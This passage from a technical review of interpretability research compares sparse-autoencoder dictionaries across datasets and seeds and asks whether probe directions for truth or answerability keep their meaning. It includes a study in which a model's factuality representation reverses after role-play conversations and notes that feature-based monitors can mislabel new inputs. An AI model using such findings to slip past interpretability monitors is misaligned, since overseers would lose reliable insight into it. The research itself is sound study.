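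The amount of data doesn't explain the gap. An SAE trained on only the instructions from the chat dataset, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the direction better than the web-text SAE. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to learn a latent for them, the same frequency argument as in the previous section.

Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers one small model, one type of SAE and one SAE per dataset. Without a second web-text SAE, we can't tell how much two of them would have differed on the same test.

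### SAEs for a single domain

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, using layer 20 activations from two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 language models. The SAEs had between 16,384 and about a million latents. They explained roughly 15–20% more variance than SAEs of the same widths from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on broad text. O'Neill and colleagues argue that training on a narrow domain frees latents that would otherwise represent common, generic patterns.

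It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the choice of domain. O'Neill and colleagues compared their SAEs with ready-made ones instead of training a broad-text SAE with their own method, so other differences in training may contribute. Their medical corpus is also narrow. About 94% of its examples are multiple-choice questions from one collection of medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues put every example into a uniform format so that the SAEs would need fewer latents for the text's structure. Such text is probably easier to reconstruct than a varied collection of clinical notes and research papers.

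To find out whether the dictionaries contain different directions, we need to match individual latents between them and know how well two dictionaries match when they are trained on the same data.

### Two seeds on the same data

A random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only this seed. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order.

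The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so they have to be paired up before two dictionaries can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner in the other dictionary and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation, and once on the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active. They counted a latent as *shared* if it had the same partner in both runs and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, and as an *orphan* otherwise.

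By this definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local minima in the SAE's loss function, because of which training from different starting points can produce different dictionaries.

They also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents were orphans in all eight comparisons with the others. If every latent had an independent 58% chance of being an orphan in each comparison, only about 1% would be orphans in all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more reproducible than others. Rarely active latents were the least likely to recur, although some orphans were often active.

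Many orphans have clear interpretations. For example, one orphan latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of the latent predicted its activity well. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it.

### Datasets compared with seeds

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* directly compares the effect of changing the dataset with the effect of changing the seed. It uses SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most comparisons use TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, 16 of which are active at a time. Three of the datasets, the Pile, OpenWebText and RedPajama, are large collections of mostly web text, and the fourth, TinyStories, is a set of synthetic children's stories. A latent counts as matched if its decoder direction is close enough to that of any latent in the other dictionary, so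 several latents can match the same one.

| Difference between the two SAEs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories or the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories or OpenWebText | 15% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| 16 or 64 active latents | 33–43% |
| Type of SAE | 43–60% |
| Seed | 55–56% |

The most informative comparison is between OpenWebText and TinyStories, because the study also compares SAEs trained on the same dataset with different seeds for each of them. Two OpenWebText SAEs match on 55% of latents and two TinyStories SAEs on 56%, but an OpenWebText SAE and a TinyStories SAE match on only 15%. Since the dictionaries are about equally stable across seeds on both datasets, the 15% can't be due to one dataset producing unusually unstable dictionaries.

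The SAEs in the dataset comparisons also started from the same seed, which probably makes them more alike than they would otherwise be. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, where every SAE had the same seed. They suspect that this contributed to the good matches other researchers found between its layers. The dataset comparisons produced fewer matches than the seed comparisons despite the shared seed, so the effect of the data may be larger than the table suggests.

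A large change between children's stories and web text is unsurprising, because the two are very different. The 29% for the Pile and RedPajama is more striking, because both are broad collections that should contain most of the same common concepts. But this figure comes from one pair of SAEs, and the study doesn't compare different seeds on either dataset. It also covers only one small network, and Peng and colleagues found considerably higher overlap in some of their tests.

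### How stable are dictionaries?

The effect of changing the dataset is only meaningful when compared with the effect of changing the seed, and researchers disagree about how large the seed effect is. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its results were robust to a change of seed, even though the seed also determined which data samples the SAE was trained on. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier reports of more than 90% overlap between seeds on GPT-2 came from narrower SAEs of the older ReLU type. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song and colleagues used the cosine similarity of dictionaries to argue in 2025 that TopK SAEs are also stable.

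Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia 160M and varied only the seed. After matching, the average cosine similarity between the dictionaries was 0.81, which suggests fairly good agreement. But on the same input, the number of latents active in both SAEs was only about 40% of the number active in at least one. Each SAE activates 40 latents at a time, so roughly 23 of the 40 coincided. This fits their proof that even identical dictionaries don't guarantee identical activity.

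In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order, and measured how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The share of these unstable latents fell with more training but levelled off at around 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

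These results look much better than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the studies differ in network, dictionary size and whether the encoder directions must also match. Both studies found that one-to-one pairing made little difference, so it is not the main reason for the gap.

The stability of latents depends heavily on the type of SAE. In the experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, between 76% and 81% of latents were stable in ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty, and less than 1% were unstable. In TopK SAEs, between 50% and 62% were stable and between 5% and 12% were unstable, although these SAEs mostly reconstructed the activations better. This gives some indirect support to the refusal experiment, because Kissane and colleagues used ReLU SAEs. A second web-text SAE might therefore have performed similarly to the first, but nobody tested this. The feature-matching study mostly used the less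 stable TopK SAEs, so its seed comparisons are essential.

An SAE's stability across seeds also depends on the dataset. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on several datasets, changing only the seed within each pair. On Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of their latents when trained on text the network had generated, about 22% on each of two instruction datasets, and 13% on a third, FLAN. Cho and colleagues suggest that SAEs are less stable when trained on text unlike the network's training data. These results fit that explanation, but in another experiment with five networks, at least one of two web datasets always gave higher overlap than the text the network had generated.

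Whatever the cause, the overlap between seeds on one dataset can't be used as the baseline for another. If an SAE trained on FLAN shared 13% of its latents with an SAE trained on web text, the dataset would appear to have a large effect compared with the 50% overlap between two web-text SAEs that differ only in seed. But 13% would be no lower than the overlap between two FLAN SAEs that differ only in seed.

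### The amount of data

Two SAEs can also differ because one was trained on less text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small random samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from the same corpus, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch, the share of matching latents on Gemma 2 2B was as follows.

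| Training tokens | Latents matching the 500-million-token SAE |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% |
| 25 million | 17% |
| 50 million | 29% |

The smaller SAEs still reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, particularly at 25 and 50 million tokens. The main comparison does not include two 500-million-token SAEs that differ only in seed, so it's unclear how close 29% is to the highest overlap we could expect.

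O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs on 49 million tokens. An SAE trained on that many tokens of general text might also match fewer than half of the latents in a fully trained SAE. If so, comparing the medical SAEs' individual latents with Gemma Scope's would show large differences even if the domain had no effect.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random part of the data should end up with the same dictionary as one trained on all of it if three conditions hold. Both SAEs must minimise the same average loss over the same population of activations, training must come close to the minimum, and only one dictionary must achieve that minimum, apart from reorderings of its latents. Changing the dataset breaks the first condition. The variation between seeds shows that at least one of the other two already fails in practice.

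Even within a single corpus, filtering or rebalancing activations before training an SAE changes the analysis distribution, which can amount to a change of dataset. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma 2 2B, the activation vectors this method selected were on average 19–29% longer than those selected at random. The resulting SAEs were worse at reconstruction, but automatically generated descriptions of their latents were more accurate in 79% of comparisons.

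### What a fair comparison requires

A sound experiment would train several SAEs with different seeds on each dataset. With three seeds for each of two datasets, there are three pairs of SAEs within each dataset and nine pairs across them. If the dictionaries overlap clearly less across datasets than within either dataset, the data have an effect beyond that of the seed. If the overlap across datasets is lower than the overlap within one dataset but not the other, the second dataset may produce unstable dictionaries. Using several seeds also shows how much the overlap varies from pair to pair.

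The SAEs being compared should have the same number of latents. In the feature-matching study, 89% of the latents in a 3,072-latent OpenWebText SAE had a match in a 12,288-latent one, but only 26% of the latents in the larger SAE had a match in the smaller one. Sparsity should also be equal, since changing the number of active latents from 16 to 64 reduced the share of latents with a match to as little as 33%. ReLU SAEs trained with identical settings can still differ in sparsity. In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the chat SAE used 57 latents per token and the web-text SAE used 63, each measured on its own data. Finally, the SAEs should be trained on the same number of tokens, and on enough of them that the dictionaries have stopped changing.

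The measured overlap also depends on the matching threshold. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two latents can both match a third and be perpendicular to each other. It's therefore better to report the overlap at several thresholds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold reduces the share of stable latents for every type of SAE they tested.

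Counting shared latents also gives every latent the same weight. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable and unstable latents, choosing four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction much less. So two dictionaries could share only half their latents but still capture most of the same structure that matters for reconstruction.

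None of the dataset comparisons above meets all of these requirements. The feature-matching study comes closest, and its OpenWebText and TinyStories results are good evidence that changing the dataset can alter the dictionary far more than changing the seed does.

### Different directions or different selections

A latent in one dictionary may have no match in another because the second SAE has no latent for that feature, in which case the two dictionaries are different selections from one larger set of features. The second SAE may instead cover the same part of the activation space with latents that point in different directions.

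The refusal results fit the first explanation well. The refusal direction is present in the network in both cases, and Kissane and colleagues rebuilt it with both SAEs, but only the chat SAE had a single latent close to it. Paulo and Belrose found interpretable orphans, which also suggests that each SAE misses features that another one finds. An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests the same. They pooled latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones. After brief additional training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE of the same size.

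But SAEs trained on identical data can also represent the same subspace with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in different SAEs lie in much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space, although their individual directions differ. They then built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs divided the plane in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that all unstable latents in real networks arise in the same way.

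If a seed can change the axes within such a region, a dataset probably can too. The feature-matching study counts only individual matches, so it can't separate a change of axes from a difference in which features the SAEs selected. Rare concepts alone seem unlikely to explain why the Pile and RedPajama SAEs matched on just 29% of latents. Some of the mismatch may come from common features that merged or split differently in the two dictionaries, or from regions like the plane in the artificial example.

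A more decisive test would compare only latents that are active reasonably often on both datasets. If the dictionaries are different selections, these latents should match about as often across datasets as they do across seeds. If they match much less often, one could then check whether they at least span the same region. Even if they don't, that wouldn't show that the network uses different directions for different inputs, since the SAE could still be combining the same features differently.

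On present evidence, dictionaries' differences on specialised concepts like refusal are best explained by differences in which directions the SAE picks out. It is unclear whether this also explains differences in the rest of the dictionary. These experiments give little reason to think that the network's own directions change from one dataset to another.

### Wider dictionaries and mixed data

If the dictionaries are different selections of features, a wider dictionary should omit fewer of them. The feature-matching study gives some support for this. On OpenWebText, 83% of the latents in a 3,072-latent SAE have a match in another SAE of the same size trained with a different seed, and 89% have a match in a 12,288-latent SAE. On TinyStories, the figures are 71% and 78%. A larger dictionary also offers more candidates for a match, which may account for some of the increase.

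Wider dictionaries agree less with each other. On OpenWebText, the overlap between two seeds falls from 83% with 3,072 latents to 66% with 6,144 and 55% with 12,288. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend. The number of matching latents still rises, from about 2,560 to 4,050 and then 6,740, so the falling overlap doesn't necessarily contradict the expectation that dictionaries converge as they grow. The number of matches grows more slowly than the dictionary because the additional latents are less reproducible on average. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, the number of guaranteed atoms also grows more slowly than the dictionary.

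Even a very wide SAE may lack features for rare concepts. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them.

Adding data from the relevant domain to an SAE's training set takes fewer resources. Kissane and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Bricken and colleagues added synthetic text about bioweapons. The SAE learned more features related to bioweapons, and in a later experiment, SAEs trained this way also improved classifiers for the topic. At a fixed width, though, latents for one subject leave fewer for everything else, so the researcher has to decide in advance which subjects matter. Kissane and colleagues had hoped to train one SAE and reuse it for any task, but after their results they considered this much less likely.

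## Does a fixed direction keep its meaning across datasets and conversations?

Someone who uses a feature to monitor a model usually finds a direction on one dataset, gives it a label such as "this statement is true", and then measures its strength on other inputs without training a new dictionary for each kind of text. The label may not fit those inputs, either because of a basis shift or because of a coefficient shift that leaves the directions unchanged. The label may also have been wrong from the start, in a way that the first dataset could not reveal.

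### One neuron and four corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence that a direction may not keep its meaning across datasets. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, the researchers kept one vector of 768 numbers from the last layer. They then tried to interpret individual neurons by reading the ten sentences in a corpus that activated each neuron most.

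Neuron 221 seems easy to interpret on any one corpus. Its top Quora sentences are questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, its top sentences begin with a date and describe an event. In the novels, they are about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were the most activating ones or chosen at random.

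| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, though there is no particular reason to think a random direction is a feature. So a clear pattern in a direction's top examples from one corpus is very weak evidence that a network uses that direction to represent anything.

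### Why the pattern changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to each corpus occupying its own region of the activation space. The corpora formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and a linear classifier could separate most of them. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus. Neighbouring activations tend to belong to similar sentences, so the top ten sentences often have something in common whatever the direction.

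They distinguish three ways in which the network might represent a concept:

- A *global concept* becomes steadily more common along some direction, wherever in the activation space one starts.
- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A *local concept* is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it becomes more common.

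To look for global concepts, they sorted the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. They did this for every neuron. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-token pairs would show a steady trend in a single corpus. Between 23% and 30% did, depending on the corpus, but only 1.9% showed one in all four.

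This is still more than chance would produce. If trends in the four corpora were independent, the expected share would be the product of the four rates, or 0.5%. For trends that go in the same direction in all four, the expected share is about 0.06% and the observed share is 1.6%. BERT seems to have some global directions, but most trends found in one corpus don't hold in the others. Some appear to reverse, since 7.4% of pairs had a steady trend in both the novels and the question-answering dataset, but only 5.9% had the same trend in both.

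None of this requires a basis shift. Suppose an activation is a sum of fixed feature directions aᵢ with strengths sᵢ. Its projection onto another direction v is then

v · x = Σᵢ sᵢ (v · aᵢ),

so v picks up every feature that isn't perpendicular to it. Say v has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a song-title feature and 0.2 with a date feature. If song titles reach a strength of 10 on Quora and dates only 2, their largest contributions are 3.0 and 0.4, and the top sentences are about songs. If the strengths in Wikipedia are 1 and 10, the contributions are 0.3 and 2.0, and the top sentences contain dates. The network represents both concepts identically in both corpora, and only the label for v has changed.

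Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one network and mainly its last layer, with a single vector for each sentence. They also chose neurons and random directions without selecting for sparse activity. SAE training encourages sparse activity, so a latent ought to keep its meaning across datasets better than those directions did.

### Latents and probes for answerability

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents for an abstract concept, *answerability*, transfer between datasets. A question is answerable if the information available is enough to answer it. The paper compared Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, to linear probes, which are classifiers that read one direction in the activations and are fitted to labelled examples.

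| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | A short text leaves out the detail in question |
| BoolQ | The passage belongs to a different yes/no question |
| Equation | The calculation includes a variable with no given value |
| Celebrity | The question asks for the age of an invented person |

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* selected latents and fitted linear probes on 2,000 SQuAD questions. At layer 31, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on new SQuAD questions, and the probes reached about 0.9. Transfer to the other datasets was uneven. Several latents and the probe did well on Equation. A few latents matched the probe on IDK and also did well on Celebrity, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. According to the paper's conference abstract, the latents' performance ranged from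 almost random to better than the linear probes.

A direction can still separate two classes when its accuracy drops on a new dataset, because accuracy also depends on a threshold. Suppose a latent's strength is 3 for answerable SQuAD questions and 1 for unanswerable ones, so the fitted threshold is 2. If the strengths on another dataset are 7 and 5, the classifier labels every question answerable and scores 50%, although the latent separates the classes perfectly. Refitting only the threshold on the new dataset shows whether the direction still separates the classes.

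Thresholds alone probably don't explain these results, because the best latents also differed between datasets. By searching on each dataset, the researchers could find a single latent that was more than 80% accurate on it. Luck in choosing among 131,000 latents doesn't account for this, since the best of that many uninformative latents would score only around 60% on 600 balanced examples, the size of the Celebrity dataset. But at layer 20, a search on SQuAD didn't return the latents that worked well on BoolQ, Equation and Celebrity.

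The simplest explanation is that the label "answerability" was too broad. A latent that separates real celebrities from invented ones may represent fame, and one that works on Equation may represent undefined variables. People group these cases under one concept, but the network may have no single direction for it. If so, a SQuAD latent that fails on Celebrity has kept its meaning, which was always narrower than its label. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference, so the latents did not depend only on one template. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on other datasets the combinations generally did no better than the best single latent.

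Heindrich and colleagues found a similar problem with linear probes. They fitted probes on ten different samples of SQuAD, and the probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on other datasets varied strongly. Small differences in a probe's direction or threshold can greatly affect its accuracy on other datasets, even if they do little harm on the data used to fit it.

Truth may also lack a single direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes work by Ying and colleagues that places truth directions on a spectrum, from those that are general to those that apply to only one domain. It also cites Natarajan and colleagues, who found that the geometry between two probes' directions predicts how well they transfer. Researchers could therefore estimate where a truth probe will work, if they have enough labelled data from each domain to fit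 a probe there.

### A factuality direction during a conversation

A language model's activation at each token depends on everything before it, so activations also change as a conversation grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this effect in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. They ran the model on generic yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, pairing each question with both possible answers. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the answer token to find a direction that separates true answers from false ones.

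Lampinen and colleagues tested their first version of this direction by telling the model that it was opposite day and showing it two examples of reversed answers. The false answers then lay further along the "factual" direction than the true ones, so the direction may simply have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. To separate this from truth, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by what is actually true, and refitted the direction.

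They measured how well the new direction separated the answers using a margin score:

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the regression's score for an answer, a⁺ is the true answer to question q and a⁻ is the false one. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that false answers do.

The researchers then replayed two conversations that other models had produced, as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way.

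| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues counted the model's claims of subjective experience as false, which some philosophers would dispute. They added the chakras conversation because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

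A conversation the researchers held with Gemma itself had a similar effect to the replayed one. When they scripted an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. But the margin hardly changed after Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model becoming conscious shifted it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations probably follow the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge hasn't changed.

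The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. The study covers only a few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions.

### What a reversed margin shows

The margin doesn't depend on a threshold, unlike the accuracy of the answerability probes. The regression's score is φ = w · x + b, where w is the fitted direction, x is the activation and b is a constant. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes b and leaves w · (x⁺ − x⁻). Since w is fixed, the reversal must come from a change in the difference between the two answers' activations.

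If activations are sums of fixed feature directions, the margin for one question is

Σᵢ (sᵢ⁺ − sᵢ⁻)(w · aᵢ),

where sᵢ⁺ and sᵢ⁻ are the strengths of feature i for the true and the false answer. The margin can change sign while w and every aᵢ stay the same. For example, the network might have a feature for "this answer is correct", which is active for "no" before the chakras conversation and for "yes" afterwards. This would be a coefficient shift. The direction would even have kept a consistent meaning, since it would still mark the answer that the network treats as correct.

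After the same conversation, the same probe still separated true from false answers to generic questions, which fits this explanation. If the conversation had rotated the factuality direction for all inputs, the margin on those questions should have fallen too. A basis shift could still have occurred, but only in activations about the conversation's topic.

The probe may also never have tracked factuality alone. Its direction might combine whether an answer is true with whether it fits the model's current role. With no conversation, the true answer also fits the role on nearly all questions. After the chakras conversation, this still holds for general facts but not for questions about chakras. Including the opposite-day examples in the regression should have removed the role's influence, but only if the network represents obeying an instruction to reverse its answers in the same way as playing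 a believer in chakras. Both this explanation and the previous one predict the stable generic margin, so it can't distinguish between them.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem with another method for finding the direction, Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for consistent signals on yes/no questions without using labels. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 that classified generic questions with at least 90% accuracy when there was no conversation. After the conversations, these directions mostly performed at or below chance on questions about the conversation topic, and often below chance even on generic questions.

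### Playing a role without a reversal

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also studied role-play, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, and found much smaller changes. They gave 15 historical personas to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One test statement for the Darwin persona was that light waves travel through a luminiferous aether, which is false but which Darwin probably believed. They built the truth probe from 800 true and 800 false statements in a standard dataset.

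A system prompt made the model identify as the persona in every test but changed the truth scores little. Giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the persona's voice had the same effect. The small changes in the scores depended on the persona. For all 15 personas, the system prompt lowered the scores of false claims the persona would have rejected more than it lowered the scores of false claims on similar topics that the persona would have believed.

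The two studies used different models and measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues compared the scores of opposite answers to one question, while Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether false statements moved towards the range typical of true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues also read the activations at the end of statements written by the user. This is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since their results changed little when they put the statements in the model's own turn.

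The content of the context may matter more. In the chakras conversation, the model's earlier turns contained claims closely related to the later questions, while the biographical examples evoked a character without stating the disputed claims. A network might reverse its representation of a claim only after similar claims have been asserted in its own earlier turns. To test this, one could give a single model both kinds of context and score the same claims with the same probe.

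### Steering with the same direction

A direction's meaning can also be its effect on the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction on activations just before the answer, then added it to the activations to see how the answers changed. With no conversation, adding the direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, it made the model less likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, its effect on consciousness questions stayed about the same.

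The chakras result is harder to dismiss than a reversed margin, because the researchers made the same change to the activations each time and varied only the context. It shows that later layers can respond to the same direction in opposite ways. This doesn't establish a basis shift, because later layers may combine the direction with information about the context. For instance, the network could represent "the true answer is yes" along a fixed direction and then reverse the answer if the role requires it, as it does on opposite day. The steering experiment also used activations at a different token from the margin scores, so it doesn't test whether the factuality direction itself affects the model's answers.

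### Representations that examples reorganise

Context can also rearrange the relationships between words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid. They generated a random walk between neighbouring words and gave the sequence to Llama 3.1 8B. To predict a possible next word, the model has to use information about which words are neighbours, and only the sequence contains that information.

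As the sequence grew, the words' average activations came to form a grid when projected onto their first two principal components. Park and colleagues measured the change with the *Dirichlet energy*,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues suggest that the network first infers the structure and then uses it to make predictions.

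*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler mechanism. Induction circuits are attention heads that predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Each word in the walk was a neighbour of the word before it, so this rule always gives a valid answer. Switching off these heads substantially reduced the model's performance. Park and colleagues had rejected a simple form of memorisation because accuracy didn't rise as it would if the model recalled each word after seeing it once or twice.

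A grid or ring can appear without any change of basis. For example, take ten words on a ring whose original activations e₁ to e₁₀ have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Suppose that context adds half of each neighbour's activation:

hᵢ = eᵢ + ½eᵢ₋₁ + ½eᵢ₊₁.

Neighbouring words now have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart 0.17, and words further apart 0. The first two principal components of these vectors place the words in a circle, in the order of the ring. But all ten original directions are still there, and only the coefficients have changed.

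An old structure can remain alongside a new one. Llama already arranges the days of the week in a circle, and Park and colleagues gave it a walk around a ring that had the days in a different order. The model learned to follow the new order, but the original circle stayed in the first two principal components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found something similar when they mixed walks over two competing graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the activations contained both structures in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying alone can't easily explain this, and that the network probably infers structure and copies neighbours in parallel.

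It is also unclear how much the network uses the new geometry. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the reorganisation but finds that models often can't use the resulting representations flexibly.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that context moves each concept in its own direction and by its own amount, although the relations between these movements are similar across models. This is evidence against representing a concept as one fixed point, but it is compatible with a fixed set of feature directions, because a concept's position can combine many features and context can change the strength of each.

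### Statistics that change along a text

These changes raise a problem for SAEs, which apply the same dictionary and sparsity rule at every position. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that this conflicts with how activations behave, because activations are not *stationary*, meaning that their statistics change with position. In two language models, the number of dimensions that the activations occupy increased steadily with position in the text, and the correlation between a token's activation and earlier ones also depended on position. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations.

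Their theoretical argument treats the SAE's penalty as a statement about which latent strengths are likely before seeing the activations. The total penalty is a sum over tokens, and a sum of log-probabilities corresponds to a product of probabilities:

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T),

where z_t contains the latent strengths at token t. All the factors are the same function, so this amounts to assuming that strengths at different tokens are independent and have the same distribution throughout.

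Ignoring the order of tokens doesn't necessarily give the wrong directions, though. Shuffling all the stored activations would leave the average loss of every possible dictionary unchanged, so correlations between tokens can't change which dictionary is best. An SAE could still use them to estimate strengths more accurately. If the distribution changes with position, that can affect which dictionary is best, because the analysis distribution is then a mixture of early and late tokens. The best dictionary for a collection of short prompts would then differ from the best one for a collection of long documents, even if they covered the same subjects.

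A fixed limit on active latents adds to the difficulty. A TopK SAE with a limit of 40 allows 40 active latents at both the fifth token and the five-hundredth, even if the later activation contains more information. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the limit is no greater than the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations. So one latent can turn off and another turn on even though the network's representation changes smoothly.

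Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that it predicts from earlier tokens and a new part:

x_t ≈ D(z_pred,t + z_new,t).

The method requires only the new part to be sparse. Trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. On the graph-tracing task, its predictable part clearly recovered the structure of the graph, while SAE latents only partly recovered it. Editing the predictable part changed the model's predictions to match the graph for four of the nine words. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the method still assumes the new parts are independent over time, which may not be true.

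The method changes the assumptions about strengths but uses the same dictionary D of directions at every position, so its success gives no evidence of a basis shift. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that earlier latent strengths helped reconstruct later activations in natural text, and that the fitted weights on those strengths were mostly positive. This offers some direct support for fixed directions, because it suggests that earlier content continues to contribute along them.

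Another response is to analyse longer stretches of text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains SAEs on the average activation over a span, partly because latents for abstract concepts often activate at scattered tokens. In a standard SAE, a concept that applies to a whole passage may therefore seem to disappear between those tokens. Averaging also changes the distribution of activations the SAE is trained on, which may change the dictionary.

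### How to detect a basis shift

As with dictionaries, detecting a basis shift with probes means fitting a second probe to the same labels in the new context and comparing the two directions. For the chakras conversation, this would mean fitting one probe to questions about chakras before the conversation and another to the same questions afterwards.

| Cosine similarity between the two probes | Likely interpretation |
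|---|---|
| Close to 1 | The direction and its use are unchanged |
| Close to −1 | The network uses the same axis but has swapped the answers, which is a coefficient shift |
| Close to 0 | The answers now differ along another axis, so a basis shift is possible |

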